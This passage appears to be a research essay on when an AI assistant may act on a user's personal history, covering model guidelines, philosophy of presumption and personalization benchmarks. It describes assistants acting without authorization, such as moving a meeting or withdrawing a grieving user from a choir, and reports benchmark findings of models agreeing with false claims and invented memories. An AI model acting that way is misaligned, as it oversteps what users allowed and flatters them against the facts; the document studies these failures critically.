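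People answered fewer questions with the trained model but read and wrote more. Its questions were about 21 words longer than the untrained model's, and fewer of them called for a yes or no. The trained model's advantage was clearest in sessions with three to five answers, and there was no statistically significant difference in sessions with one or none. An assistant can't reasonably ask Dana four questions about a six-word remark, so this result may not help her much.

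The assistants in the study also had no personal history to draw on, whereas a history like Dana's should make some questions unnecessary. The participants could look at their target the whole time, while Dana may not have decided what she wants. A disappointing image harms nobody, so the study gives no evidence about when a mistake is bad enough to justify a question.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

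OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models are public documents that describe how each company wants its models to behave. Both are relevant to remarks like Dana's, though neither company gives its models a probability threshold for acting.

In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) told its models to consider the intent behind an instruction as well as its literal wording, drawing on "user history if available." It also told them never to pursue goals on their own in ways that aren't "directly stated or logically dictated by the instructions." Together, these rules probably mean that history can help a model understand an instruction but can't replace one. In OpenAI's example, a user is having difficulties with a peer, and the assistant may suggest ways to approach the peer but must not message the peer on its own. Taken strictly, the second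 rule would forbid acting on any hint, because a hint neither states a request nor logically implies one, but OpenAI probably didn't mean that, given what it wrote about intent.

That still doesn't settle Dana's case, because the assistant can't be sure that she has given an instruction at all. More useful here is OpenAI's advice for unclear goals, which is that a model that can take actions should keep down the "expected irreversible costs" of a misunderstanding. This is close to the expected-cost rule, but it counts only irreversible costs. In another example, a user asks the assistant to delete old promotional emails and cancel unread newsletters. The recommended reply offers to archive the emails instead and to show the user a list of newsletters before unsubscribing, so that a mistake would do less harm.

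OpenAI also required an agreed "scope of autonomy," which covers what the assistant may do, which side effects are acceptable and when it must stop to check. The assistant may not go outside the scope even if that seems to be in the user's best interest. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, this rule dates from September 2025, and the agreement can be explicit or implicit. When Dana used the same phrase before, she let the assistant move meetings, which might count as implicit agreement. But the Model Spec called for a "clear, mutually understood" scope, and it would be hard to say what she had agreed to, because she may have been approving each move individually.

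OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a subsection on considering context carefully explains how conversations and memories should inform a model's understanding of what people intend. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) compares the old and new texts and finds them similar in philosophy and practice. By his summary, models should use a person's history to adjust their answers without overgeneralizing from it, overriding the details of a request or revealing private information.

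He also quotes a passage saying that a model should not treat its prediction of what a user might eventually decide as "a decision the user has already made." The passage is about people who might decide against something, such as sending an angry email, but it applies to Dana too. The assistant's 0.8 is a prediction about her, and as far as it knows, she hasn't decided anything yet. Users can also now explicitly override the rule on controlling side effects, a change Mowshowitz regrets. Dana could therefore tell her assistant to stop checking with her about small changes.

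*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published in January, leaves more room for judgment. It asks Claude to interpret what people want "neither too literally nor too liberally." Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several words, so offering just one could be too literal. Someone who wants an essay to flow better probably doesn't want its content changed, so rewriting the argument would be too liberal. For Dana, replying "Sounds like a busy day!" is probably too literal, given her record, and clearing her whole afternoon is certainly too liberal. Moving one meeting falls somewhere in between, so this guidance alone doesn't settle whether the assistant should do it.

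Claude should also look for the most plausible interpretation, avoid assuming too much about what a user "really" wants, and ask when there is "genuine ambiguity." Dana's remark most plausibly means that she wants a meeting moved. The stakes determine whether a one in five chance of being wrong makes the remark genuinely ambiguous. That chance is too high for the interview but low enough to ignore for the reminder. A model that judged ambiguity from the words alone would treat both cases the same way.

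In the constitution's example of a user who wants one bug fixed, Claude should point out other bugs it notices but not necessarily fix them. Offering Dana a draft is similar because the assistant raises the possibility of a move and leaves the decision to her. Askell and colleagues also warn that being unhelpful is never automatically safe, which corresponds to the loss of 2.4 from doing nothing in Dana's example.

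Both companies' guidance therefore favors offering to move the one-to-one. Their guidance might differ on the private reminder if Dana had never discussed what the assistant may do. OpenAI's rule on scope would require at least an implicit agreement before the assistant moved the reminder, whereas Anthropic's guidance on interpretation seems to leave this to Claude's judgment.

Models do not reliably behave as these two documents describe. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the Model Spec as a target that is usually up to three months ahead of current behavior, and Anthropic warns that Claude may fall short of its constitution. In tests, models often guess when they should ask (see the section on measuring errors).

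### When questions become a burden

An assistant that keeps asking questions can be more trouble than doing the work yourself, but on the figures for Dana, asking every time would have been less of a burden than always acting or never acting. Over the 20 days when she wrote "a bit much," the total burden on her would have been 20 if the assistant had asked a question each time and 10 if it had offered a draft. It would have been 40 if the assistant had moved a meeting every time, because of the four mistakes, and 48 if it had never done anything, because of the 16 missed requests.

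These totals are right only if the twentieth question is no more annoying than the first, which is doubtful, and if Dana reads what she approves. OpenAI warned in 2025 that asking users to confirm trivial actions could get them into the habit of confirming everything. Suppose Dana starts accepting drafts without looking, and half of the wrong ones get past her. The expected loss from a draft then rises from 0.5 to 1.5, which is more than that from a question. An open question such as "Which meeting should I move, if any?" is harder to answer without thinking, because she has to name a meeting.

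The best reply to the objection is that one answer can cover many later occasions. The assistant might ask, "When you call a day a bit much, should I move an internal one-to-one without checking?" If Dana says yes, she has given a standing instruction. Suppose this longer question takes her 3 units of effort, and each later use of the phrase saves her the 0.5 units she would have spent on a draft. After six uses, or about two and a half months at her usual rate, she has saved as much effort as the question took. It wouldn't be worth asking about a phrase she has used only once.

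The instruction should cover what the phrase means as well as what the assistant may do. If Dana only gives permission to move one-to-ones, she may keep grumbling about busy days in the same words, and the assistant will still be wrong one time in five. If she knows that "a bit much" will get a meeting moved, she can choose different words when she just wants to complain, so the phrase becomes a much better sign of a request.

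The assistant also has to avoid treating approval of one action as a standing rule. If it asks "Shall I move Priya to Friday?" and Dana says yes, she has approved only that move. To get a rule for future moves, the assistant has to ask for one and state its limits, such as "only internal one-to-ones, and nothing in the evening".

A general question is also harder for Dana to answer well than one about this Thursday, because she has to predict what she will want on future days. She will probably give a better answer after she has accepted a few drafts and seen what the assistant tends to choose. OpenAI's 2025 rules also required every agreed scope to have a time limit, after which the assistant had to stop until the user confirmed a new one. A short limit would bring back the repeated questions that the instruction was meant to prevent, but a review every few months would take Dana very little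 time.

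## When relying on a person's past becomes presumption

Suppose the assistant correctly guesses that Dana wants her one-to-one with Priya moved, moves it to Friday, and tells Dana. The new time suits everyone, including Priya, but Dana writes back, "I hadn't asked you to do that." This outcome scored zero in the earlier table, the best possible result, so if Dana has grounds to object, the table is incomplete.

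Presumption is acting on a reading of the user that the assistant was not entitled to act on, even if the reading is correct. (The word has another sense, which Engel (2021) examines in *Dr Livingstone, I Presume?*: an attitude towards a claim, such as a court's towards a defendant's innocence. An assistant presumes in that sense whenever it interprets a hint, and nobody need object.)

The case depends on the difference between wanting something and asking for it, which the earlier figures blur. The assistant's 0.8 is the probability that Dana wants a meeting moved, and people want many things they haven't asked for. If "Thursday is a bit much" was a request, she has little reason to complain that the assistant did what she asked. Suppose instead that she was only grumbling, and that she wanted the meeting moved but hadn't yet decided to do anything about it.

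Several other faults resemble presumption. If Dana had wanted to keep all six meetings, the move would be an error, but errors aren't always presumptuous. An assistant can also err by misapplying a standing instruction she really gave. Paternalism means overriding someone's wishes for her own good, for example by clearing Thursday because Dana works too hard. Here the assistant tried to do what she wanted. A privacy violation means sending information where it doesn't belong (the subject of contextual integrity), but Priya learned only a new time. Stereotyping means judging a person by her group, but the assistant used Dana's own record. The assistant's helpfulness doesn't rule out presumption. Stout argues in *Adopting roles* that a benevolent act isn't generous if it is presumptuous and intrusive.

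A designer could treat presumption as another penalty. On the earlier scale, having to approve a draft carried a penalty of 0.5 for Dana. If she minds the assistant acting unasked more than that, even when it does what she wanted, then drafting is always better than acting, however sure the assistant is. But this doesn't explain why she would mind or show whether she would be right to.

### The argument from authority

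One explanation is that a request authorizes an act and a forecast does not:

1. Dana's calendar is hers to arrange, so others may change it only with her authorization.
2. A request from her authorizes the change she requests.
3. A forecast that she would welcome a change does not authorize it, however accurate the forecast is.
4. So an assistant that moves a meeting on a forecast alone acts without authorization, even when the forecast is right.

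The third premise is the contested one. One argument for it is that a friend who is certain Dana would sign a petition still isn't allowed to sign it for her. A notice to Priya is a little like a signature, because Priya will take it as Dana's decision.

Giving an assistant access to information doesn't authorize it to act. *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI* (2026) distinguishes what a user lets a system perceive, whether it may take part, and what kinds of help it may give. One participant had the system observe silently so that it would have the context when asked for help later. Dana may likewise have shared her calendar so that the assistant could answer questions well.

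One objection is that good human assistants often act without being asked, and people thank them for it. Someone who has run an executive's diary for ten years can see six meetings on a Thursday, move one and mention it afterwards without seeming presumptuous. If a person may act on a prediction of what the executive wants, the objection goes, software should be allowed to do the same.

The best reply is that the diary-keeper relies on a tacit agreement as well as a prediction of what her employer wants. She has moved meetings before and told her employer, who could easily have objected but was pleased, and each knows the other remembers this. A newcomer who had studied the same ten years of records might predict just as well, but would have no such agreement and would be wise to ask first.

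Dana's tacit agreement therefore depends on what she accepted. If the assistant moved meetings after earlier remarks, told her each time and heard "perfect," she is partly responsible for its belief that it may do so again. If it offered drafts and she approved them, she has agreed only to receive drafts. If it moved meetings without telling her, she has agreed to nothing. Even the strongest tacit agreement is weaker than a standing instruction. It covers only acts much like the ones she accepted and can't override her rule about client meetings.

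The reply awkwardly implies that no earlier acceptance can have authorized the first unasked act. Either the diary-keeper's job already included such acts, or she presumed a little and her employer forgave her. I think the second is common among people and mostly harmless. But it is a poor model for a product, because a company that lets its assistant try one unasked act on every user to see who objects is imposing on all of them.

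### The argument from deniability

Dana may also have had a reason for not asking outright. Pinker, Nowak and Lee, in *The logic of indirect speech* (2008), start from a driver who considers bribing a police officer without knowing whether the officer is honest. Say the bribe is $50, a ticket costs $200, an arrest costs $5,000 and half of all officers are honest. (Apart from the $50, these figures are illustrative.) The driver's expected costs are:

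| What the driver does | Corrupt officer | Honest officer | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | $200 | $200 | $200 |
| Offers $50 openly | $50 | $5,000 | $2,525 |
| Hints at a bribe | $50 | $200 | $125 |

Hinting at a bribe has an advantage because a corrupt officer will act on words too vague to support an arrest by an honest one. If both responded to the same degree of directness, that advantage would disappear.

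Pinker and colleagues extend this to cases without legal penalties. A diner who openly offers the head waiter a bribe for a table risks awkwardness, because the offer treats him as a trading partner when he expects deference. If the diner only hints, the worst outcome is a long wait. They also explain why people hint even when everyone understands the hint. If Harry invites Sally to see his etchings and she declines, she understands his proposition and he understands her refusal, but neither can be sure the other knows that. Pinker and colleagues write that deniability in such cases "doesn't have to be plausible, only possible." Harry and Sally can go on as friends, which would be harder after an open proposition.

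Applied to an assistant, the argument runs:

1. People sometimes hint in order to keep the option of not having asked.
2. They are entitled to keep that option.
3. Acting openly on the hint treats it as a request and removes the option.
4. So acting openly on a hint can take something from the speaker, even when the reading is right.

Unlike the argument from authority, this argument applies even if Dana was making a request. Suppose she has already postponed Priya twice this month and doesn't want to ask a third time. If the assistant writes to Priya, "Dana has asked to move your meeting," it has understood what Dana wants but told Priya that she is asking again, which Dana wanted to avoid.

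The first premise is doubtful when the listener is a machine. Lee and Pinker, in *Rationales for Indirect Speech* (2010), describe a speaker who wants deniability because the hearer may be antagonistic. Dana's assistant can't arrest her, and she has no friendship with it to damage. She may hint out of habit, or because six words are quicker to type than twelve. Pinker and colleagues mention computers only to say that designers must stop them from taking indirect requests literally. Their paper offers a theory with predictions and doesn't test how people talk to software.

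Still, other people can often see what the assistant does. Priya receives the notice, and Dana's employer may be able to read the assistant's log. Pinker and colleagues argue that an open statement keeps its meaning as people repeat it, whereas a hint depends on its context. Logging "User requested postponement" turns Dana's hint into an open statement, but logging her own words does not. The argument therefore has some force when an act or a record reaches other people, and little when the assistant changes a reminder that only Dana can see.

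It also conflicts with the earlier advice to make a private phrase common ground by showing Dana how the assistant understands it. Saying "When you say that, you usually want a meeting moved" makes misunderstandings less likely, but it also makes her hints harder to deny. A fair compromise is to make an offer without attributing a request to her, such as "Thursday looks full. Would you like Priya's meeting on Friday instead?" Dana can accept without having asked, or say no, and Priya hears nothing until Dana answers.

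### The argument from being treated as predictable

Dana might also object to having her remark treated as a symptom. In *What We Epistemically Owe To Each Other* (2019), the philosopher Rima Basu discusses a film scene in which the young Sherlock Holmes meets Watson and deduces that Watson is a doctor's son who likes custard tarts. Holmes is right about both and has evidence, including a stain on Watson's lapel. Watson replies, "There's no need to be rude." Basu thinks people resent Holmes because he observes them as objects to predict and manage, even when his conclusions are trivial and true.

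Marušić and White (2018), in *How Can Beliefs Wrong?*, develop a similar idea from the philosopher P. F. Strawson, who distinguished between taking part in a relationship with someone and viewing that person from outside as something to handle. In their example, a remorseful partner promises not to betray your trust again. You can believe them, distrust them, or estimate from their character and circumstances that there is a 60% chance they will keep the promise. The estimate may be accurate, but you have then relied on evidence about your partner instead of on their word.

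The argument for Dana would be:

1. We owe it to people to respond to what they say as coming from someone with reasons who makes decisions.
2. An assistant that reads Dana's remark only through her record responds to it as evidence about what she will do.
3. So it fails to give her something she is owed, even if its prediction is right.

Enoch and Spectre, in *There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing*, deny that a belief by itself can wrong anyone ("doxastic" means "relating to belief"). In a case they share with Basu, someone who has given up drinking comes home smelling of wine that another guest spilled, and their partner concludes that they have relapsed. The belief hurts, but Enoch and Spectre argue that it would hurt in much the same way if the partner formed no belief and only went from 10% to 80% confident. Yet it is hard to see how anyone could have a moral duty to ignore the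 smell of wine when judging how likely a relapse is. If morality did demand belief against the evidence, the partner would have to think, "The evidence says you drank, and I refuse to believe it," which is barely coherent and would offer little comfort.

This objection matters here because a probability of 0.8 is what the assistant has. *Belief, blame, and inquiry* (2023) argues that forming a belief closes an inquiry, while adjusting a probability doesn't, and uses this difference to defend the view that a belief can wrong someone. Even on that defense, the assistant doesn't wrong Dana by calculating 0.8, but it may wrong her by treating the question as closed before she has had her say. Enoch and Spectre would agree in practice, since they accept duties closely related to belief, such as hearing a person out and not giving up the search for evidence too soon.

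The argument is stronger when it concerns how the assistant treats Dana's words than when it concerns what the assistant believes. Suppose she writes, "Leave Thursday as it is," and her record shows that nine times out of ten she says this and then moves something by Wednesday night. An assistant acting on that prediction would move the meeting now. Marušić and White discuss a scene from *The Talented Mr. Ripley* in which Marge brings evidence of foul play to her missing fiancé's father, who dismisses it as "female intuition." In their view, he wrongs her mainly by explaining her suspicion away when he should have answered it. An assistant that overrides "leave it" because Dana rarely sticks to it does something similar, even if it has excellent evidence of what she will want by Wednesday. It could instead point out that she has no break between ten and four, which is a reason she can accept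 or reject, and leave the decision to her.

These arguments are also difficult to apply to software, because Basu and Marušić and White are writing about what people owe one another. A language model may have no attitude to Dana, in which case it would make no sense for her to resent it. Basu allows that Holmes would have lighter obligations if he could not relate to people in any other way. Dana can still complain to the developers, who could have built an assistant that asks. But a developer who chose a default setting has not been studying Dana, so this argument is weaker against an assistant than against a colleague. Basu also concedes that predicting people well is sometimes how we show that we care, and that treating them as predictable can be "licensed, excused, or even invited."

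### What users find intrusive

Recent studies suggest that people mind some uses of their history much more than others, and that accuracy doesn't fully explain the difference. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) showed 18 regular ChatGPT users what a model could infer about them from their past conversations. Each participant picked six inferences, and the software added the six most sensitive of the rest. Participants rated the resulting 215 inferences (one was missing) on five-point scales.

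Average comfort was high, at 4.0, but 14 of the 18 participants were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Comfort with inferences that participants found intrusive averaged 3.2 when the inference was unsurprising and 1.7 when it also surprised them. Participants judged 166 of the inferences accurate, but considered 23 of these (13.9%) not worth the system having. One person who used ChatGPT mainly for work saw no need for it to remember anything about family.

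Participants were fairly comfortable with the AI company using an inference to improve conversations (3.8), but much less comfortable with outside services using it to personalize actions taken on their behalf (2.3). Dana's assistant acts on her behalf but isn't an outside service, so it is unclear which figure applies. Participants also rated inferences that were laid out for them to inspect, and encountering one in the middle of a task may feel quite different.

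In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 participants compared pairs of answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. The same model wrote both answers, one with access to memories about the participant and one without. The researchers varied how strongly they told the model to use the memories. They kept 821 judgments.

| Instruction to the model | Preferred the answer with memories | Preferred the answer without | No preference |
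|---|---|---|---|
| Use memories only if they meaningfully improve the answer | 43% | 41% | 16% |
| Use memories where relevant | 39% | 42% | 19% |
| Use memories whenever possible | 35% | 49% | 16% |

The study used questions selected because memory changed their answers a lot, so these figures don't describe everyday use. Preferences were also unstable. When ten participants repeated some comparisons three days later, they favored the same answer 68% of the time. Among the clearest judgments, people tended to reject answers that assumed more about them than the question established, although headings and length influenced their choices more. The paper warns that a predicted preference isn't consent to collect, keep or disclose personal information.

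Other studies found little or no discomfort. In *ProAgent* (2025), 20 people tried a system that offered help unasked. Of these, 75% said it wasn't intrusive and the rest were neutral. Participants found some competing systems less useful because those systems often asked whether the user needed help instead of giving it. In *Not Forgotten* (2026), a robot's personal memory had no measurable effect on how disturbing people found the robot (effect size 0.00), but they saw only one video, in which the remembered preferences were fairly flattering.

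*From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (2026) tested an assistant that starts a conversation about what a user's feed contains but changes nothing until the user clicks. People rated the acceptability of its initiative 5.6 out of 7 and felt as much in control as when they started the chat themselves. In earlier design work, two participants compared a more proactive version to "someone looking over my shoulder." Even suggestions can be too much for some people. One writer in *Towards Cognitive Process-Aware Proactive Writing Support* (2026) welcomed unasked help with phrasing but felt that unasked ideas about themes invaded their territory, though others in the study liked them.

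These results fit the advice to offer Dana a draft. They are weaker evidence about her complaint, because she can ignore an unwanted suggestion more easily than a moved meeting.

### Three difficult requests

A man has ordered the same groceries every Friday for a year, including two bottles of wine. Then he tells his assistant that he has stopped drinking, and he orders nothing for six weeks. Now he writes, "The usual, please."

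His request invites the assistant to rely on his past, so the assistant has the authority to do so. Sending the wine would be a bad but ordinary mistake. The assistant should probably show him the list without the wine before it pays, and not mention the change. If he has decided to drink again, he can add the bottles without explaining himself, and refusing to order them would be paternalistic. Asking "Are you still not drinking?" would make him answer a suspicion, like the person with wine on their sleeve.

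In the next case, a woman whose husband died last month writes late at night, "I can't do Thursdays any more." On Thursdays they used to sing in a choir together. When she has written "I can't do" in the past, she has wanted something cancelled, so the assistant withdraws her from the choir. Even if she would have left anyway, she has strong grounds to object, because she was telling it something, not asking for anything, and part of the value of saying such things at night is that nothing has happened by morning. A draft was the cautious option in Dana's case, but here even drafting a resignation letter would be presumptuous, because the woman hasn't raised the question of leaving.

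The assistant can also misuse this history by bringing it up at the wrong time. Guo, He and Quan (2026), in *Before Bringing It Up*, interviewed 14 users of AI companions, eight of them specifically about memory. One was happily singing karaoke when her companion asked if she was okay, because she had been low two days before. In *Customizing Emotional Support* (2025), a participant suggested letting users block certain memories and reactivate them later, because people's readiness to revisit the past changes with their feelings.

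The last case is a user who deliberately acts out of character. One person Guo and colleagues interviewed told a companion that she wanted something iced that day, and it reminded her to avoid cold drinks, as it had learned to do. "He does not respect my current choice," she said. Similarly, Dana might turn down every evening event for eight months, then ask the assistant to accept an invitation to a Friday quiz, and it might reply, "You usually decline evening events. Are you sure?"

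She asked clearly, so she has authorized the act, and there is no hint she might want to deny. If the reply is objectionable, only the argument from being treated as predictable explains why. The assistant is treating her decision as a probable mistake because it doesn't match her record. Her habit of staying in isn't a reason against going to the quiz, unlike a clash with a flight, which the assistant should mention.

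### "Because you usually want it"

A designer who wants a single test might ask whether the user would accept the explanation "I did this because you usually want it." The man who asked for the usual groceries would accept it for most of his list. The widow and the woman who wanted an iced drink would not. In the central case, Dana could say, "I do usually want it, and you still should have asked." The explanation is true but doesn't justify the act, so the test can detect presumption that measuring accuracy would miss.

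This test is weak because the assistant has to predict whether she would accept the explanation, and that prediction gives it no more permission than predicting that she would make the request. After small, reversible acts, the assistant could give the explanation and see how she responds. But she will be more forgiving if the act worked out well, and some people accept almost anything to avoid an argument. Stating the explanation also makes a hint harder to deny. In the grocery example, saying it aloud would be worse than quietly leaving out the wine, so the test should be whether the user would accept the explanation if told, and the assistant shouldn't have to give it every time.

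The wording is also slightly wrong, because it is about what Dana wants and her complaint is about what she allowed. "I did this because you've let me do it before when you said that" is better. Dana can check it against her own memory, and it is false if all she ever did was approve drafts. But if the widow had let her assistant cancel things before when she used those words, the assistant could truthfully give the same explanation for withdrawing her from her choir, and the withdrawal would still be a mistake. To avoid it, the assistant has to recognize that what she allowed before her husband died may not cover what she says now.

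## Measuring errors in the use of personal history

Evaluators have to settle what counts as an error, and who decides, before they can measure errors. For example, suppose an assistant withdraws a widow from her choir before she has decided to leave. A test of whether it predicted her choice correctly will record a success if she would have left anyway.

Dana is the best authority on what she wanted, but an imperfect one. She may not have made up her mind on Tuesday, and by Friday she may remember wanting whatever turned out well. Other people are affected too. If the assistant tells Priya about the chemotherapy, Dana's mother has a say in whether that was acceptable. Researchers can rarely ask the people concerned, so they rely on labels chosen in advance, annotators, or language models that play the user or grade the answers.

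### A grid of errors

Two questions sort most of the errors. One is whether Dana's history should have affected the response, and the other is whether it did.

| | History should have mattered | History should not have mattered |
|---|---|---|
| **It did** | Appropriate use: "Thursday is a bit much" gets an offer to move Priya's one-to-one | Over-personalization: a question about Thursday's weather gets a remark about how Dana dislikes busy days |
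| **It didn't** | Under-personalization: "Sounds like a busy day!" | Appropriate restraint: the weather, and nothing else |

The top left cell, where the history should have mattered and did, can still contain failures. The assistant may use the wrong part of the history, for instance by treating Tom's remarks as Dana's. It may also understand Dana correctly but move the meeting without her permission, which is presumption. The grid can't show presumption, so evaluators also need to check whether Dana had allowed the act.

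It is hard to tell whether the history made a difference, because many assistants would suggest moving an internal one-to-one on a crowded day without knowing anything about Dana. A tester therefore has to run the same request without the history and compare the results. Another method is to reverse a stored preference and see whether the answer reverses too. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* reports that, on questions that called for a neutral answer, reversing the user's preference moved 94.8% of the responses to the opposite side.

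### Why each error needs its own rate

Suppose Dana sends 200 requests, of which 20 depend on her history and 180 don't. Her assistant ignores the history in 5 of the 20 and wrongly uses it in 18 of the 180. Its under-personalization rate is 25% and its over-personalization rate is 10%. Its pooled error rate is 23 in 200, or 11.5%. An assistant with no memory would do better on the pooled measure, at 10%, even though it would fail all 20 requests that need history, because it would fail none of the others.

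The denominator for presumption should be the number of times the assistant understood Dana correctly but had no permission to act. If there were six such cases and the assistant acted in three, the rate is 50%. Dividing by all 200 requests would give 1.5%, which makes a serious problem look negligible.

Most tests cover only part of the grid. If no request in a test needs the history, the test can't detect under-personalization, and a model that ignores everything it has stored will get full marks. RPEval and PersistBench, described earlier, avoid this by including both requests that need the history and requests that don't.

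### How far personal history intrudes

Hu, Long and colleagues (2026), in *OP-Bench*, compared agents with and without memory on 1,700 questions. They took the histories of 20 users from LoCoMo, an existing collection of long synthetic dialogues, and wrote questions designed to provoke three kinds of error:

- **Irrelevance** (418 questions). A user who often talks about cooking asks about the difference between HTTP and HTTPS. Some of these questions contain bait, as when a software engineer asks how to entertain a visiting six-year-old.
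- **Sycophancy** (400 questions). The user states something false, makes a one-sided claim about values or "remembers" telling the agent something that isn't in its memory.
- **Repetition** (882 questions). The user asks several related questions, and the score falls as the answers become more alike.

Hu and colleagues tested six language models, each without memory and with each of five memory systems. Every memory system lowered every model's overall score, by 26.2% to 61.1% of its score without memory. On questions unrelated to the user, GPT-4o-mini scored 99.9 out of 100 without memory, 77.6 with a simple search of past messages and 42.7 with MemOS, a more elaborate system. The systems that summarize and organize memories generally did worse than simple search.

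The runs without memory also show which failures memory doesn't explain. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored only 26 on the false memories with no memory at all, so it was already prone to agree with invented recollections before simple search lowered its score to 16.

These drops are much larger than an ordinary user should expect. To build the test, annotators looked at two answers to each candidate question, one written with memory and one without. They kept the question only if they judged the answer with memory inappropriate compared with the other. They discarded about 60% of the 4,289 questions they reviewed. The test is therefore useful for comparing memory systems, but it can't show how often memory makes an answer worse.

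The overall scores are also awkward to compare across models. Judging by the published figures, GPT-4o-mini's score gives the three kinds of error equal weight, while the other models' scores in the main results give every question equal weight, so repetition counts for more than half. If GPT-4o-mini's score were calculated the second way, its drop with simple search would be about 26% instead of the reported 32.7%. Repetition is also the least clearly wrong of the three errors, because if Dana asks three questions about working from home, good answers may well have something in common.

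PRISK, the framework introduced in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, covers 13 newer models and separates two sources of personal context. One is a profile of ten attributes such as age, job, health and preferences, and the other is a set of memories that the system retrieves from past conversations. The paper reports an "average drop of 45.9% in irrelevant personalization," which sounds like an improvement. The drop is actually in a score on which 100 means no irrelevant personal references. The percentages are also differences in points, unlike the relative drops in OP-Bench. Averaging the published scores of the 13 models gives:

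| Score (100 is best) | No personal context | Profile and memories | Drop in points | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding irrelevant personal references | 100 | 54 | 45.9 | 46% |
| Offering the options useful to this user | 81 | 40 | 41.7 | 51% |
| Resisting sycophancy | 87 | 25 | 61.7 | 71% |

For the middle row, the researchers collected all the options that a model gave to 50 personas asking for the same advice. They then marked which options would be useful to each persona and checked how many of those the model had offered that persona. One model offered 81% of the useful options when it didn't know whom it was advising, but only 40% when it did. The missing options depended partly on attributes such as the persona's gender, age and health.

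Scores differed widely between models, which the averages don't show. With both kinds of context, GPT-5.4-mini scored 96.5 for avoiding irrelevant references and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 15.6. None of the questions needed personal history, so a model may have scored high because it judged relevance well or because it routinely ignores what it knows about the user.

### Why it intrudes, and what reduces it

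In PRISK, the profile caused most of the irrelevant references. With retrieved memories alone, every model scored at least 84 for avoiding them, but with the profile alone, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 11. The profile was always in the input, whereas a separate step first decided whether to search the memories. The memory systems that Hu and colleagues tested had no effective step of this kind and returned many entries even for questions unrelated to anything the user had discussed.

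Once a memory is in the input, models seem to give it a lot of weight. Hu and colleagues measured attention, which is roughly how much a model draws on each part of its input as it produces the next word. After adjusting for length, they found that models attended more than twice as much to the retrieved memories as to the user's question. This fits their description of the problem as "memory hijacking" but doesn't prove it, because a model may have to attend to a memory to reject it, and attention alone doesn't show what the model did with the information.

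Their remedy, Self-ReCheck, has a language model decide separately whether each retrieved memory would help answer the question. Only the memories that pass go to the model writing the answer. This improved OP-Bench scores by 29% on average across five memory systems, and scores for recalling facts on LoCoMo rose by 3%. They tried it only with Qwen3-8B, a small model that is now old.

The PRISK paper tested a similar idea by having models first reason about whether they needed the profile and memories. Claude Haiku 4.5's score for avoiding irrelevant references rose from 15.6 to 91.0, but its score for offering useful options rose only from 30.6 to 38.9. Evidently, a personal fact can still narrow a model's advice after the model stops mentioning it. This is worse for the user in one respect, because a missing option is harder to notice than a remark about her job.

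### Learning how someone wants to be helped

For an assistant like Dana's, it matters at least as much whether history helps when it should. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Why Bother Me Again?* with MemPABench, a simulated world in which an assistant can read and change a user's email, calendar and other records. The assistant has to learn 14 preferences about how the user wants to be helped. One is how much it may do before getting approval. Another is whether it should guess missing details, ask for all of them at once or ask for one at a time. Each preference has two or three options, and a user may want one at work and another in personal life, so the assistant has 28 settings to learn per user.

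Four simulated users each have 99 sessions with the assistant, spread over four simulated months. In 94 of these, the assistant carries out a task and the user reacts to its behavior without naming the right setting. In the other five, which are scripted, something the assistant does leads the user to change one preference. At the end, the assistant gets a short new task for each of the 28 settings and must declare which setting it chooses. The main score is how often it chooses correctly, so it doesn't depend on anyone's judgment of the answers.

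Li and colleagues ran four language models with four memory systems. One system keeps a summary file that the model always reads, and the other three search stored messages or extracted memories. They also ran each model with no memory and, as a reference, with the correct setting written into its input. The averages over the four models were:

| | Correct setting | Correct both at work and in personal life | Correct both before and after a change |
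|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 49.6% | 21.8% | 11.2% |
| Search-based memory (three systems) | about 50% | 20–22% | 11–15% |
| Summary file | 59.2% | 14.4% | 25.4% |
| Told the correct setting | 99.0% | 99.5% | 98.3% |

Random choice would be correct 45.2% of the time, so 50% after months of feedback is a poor result. The summary file improved on having no memory by 9.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.9 to 15.6. The three search-based systems made no detectable difference.

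The middle column covers only preferences for which the user wants different settings at work and in personal life. An assistant that always uses the same default must get one of the two wrong, so low scores without memory are largely a result of the test's design. The summary file didn't improve even on these low scores. Its score was lower, though the difference could be due to chance. The file clearly led the assistant to apply preferences too widely. In 26.9% of these pairs, the assistant applied the right setting for one context to the other as well, compared with 6.0% without memory. One user had asked in a personal session to take one task at a time. The file recorded this as a general rule, and three of the four models then followed it at work, where the user wanted everything organized in one reply.

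The same built-in handicap affects the last column, because a fixed default can't be right both before and after a change. The summary file did help here, but even with it the assistant got both settings right only about a quarter of the time.

When told the right setting, the models nearly always chose it, so they could understand these preferences, but they didn't always act on them. For the five settings that were hardest to carry out, the models' behavior matched a correct choice only 60% of the time, compared with 95% for the other 25 settings in use. Memory alone can't correct habits like that of one model, which chose to hide its reasoning and then added a section headed "Why that day:" with three reasons.

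Preferences about what the assistant does were also harder for the models than preferences about how it writes. Without memory, the models chose the right setting for their actions 40.3% of the time, slightly worse than chance, and the summary file raised this to 54.3%. These settings would matter most to Dana because they determine whether the assistant moves her meeting or asks first.

### Stored but not found

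To find out why search didn't help, Li and colleagues examined the input each model had just before it chose. A preference that applied appeared in 60 of 111 sampled inputs (54%) with the summary file, but in only 7 of 334 (2%) with the search-based systems. The searches mostly returned events from earlier sessions, such as which tasks the assistant had done and for whom.

In one case, a user had objected to a reminder that the assistant sent unprompted. When a similar occasion arose, simple search returned the old reminder but not the objection, and the assistant wrongly concluded that it should contact the user unprompted again. Simple search keeps every message, so it can miss a preference the user expressed only during the search itself. For the other two systems, the evidence that they had stored the preferences comes from only two cases, both involving the same user.

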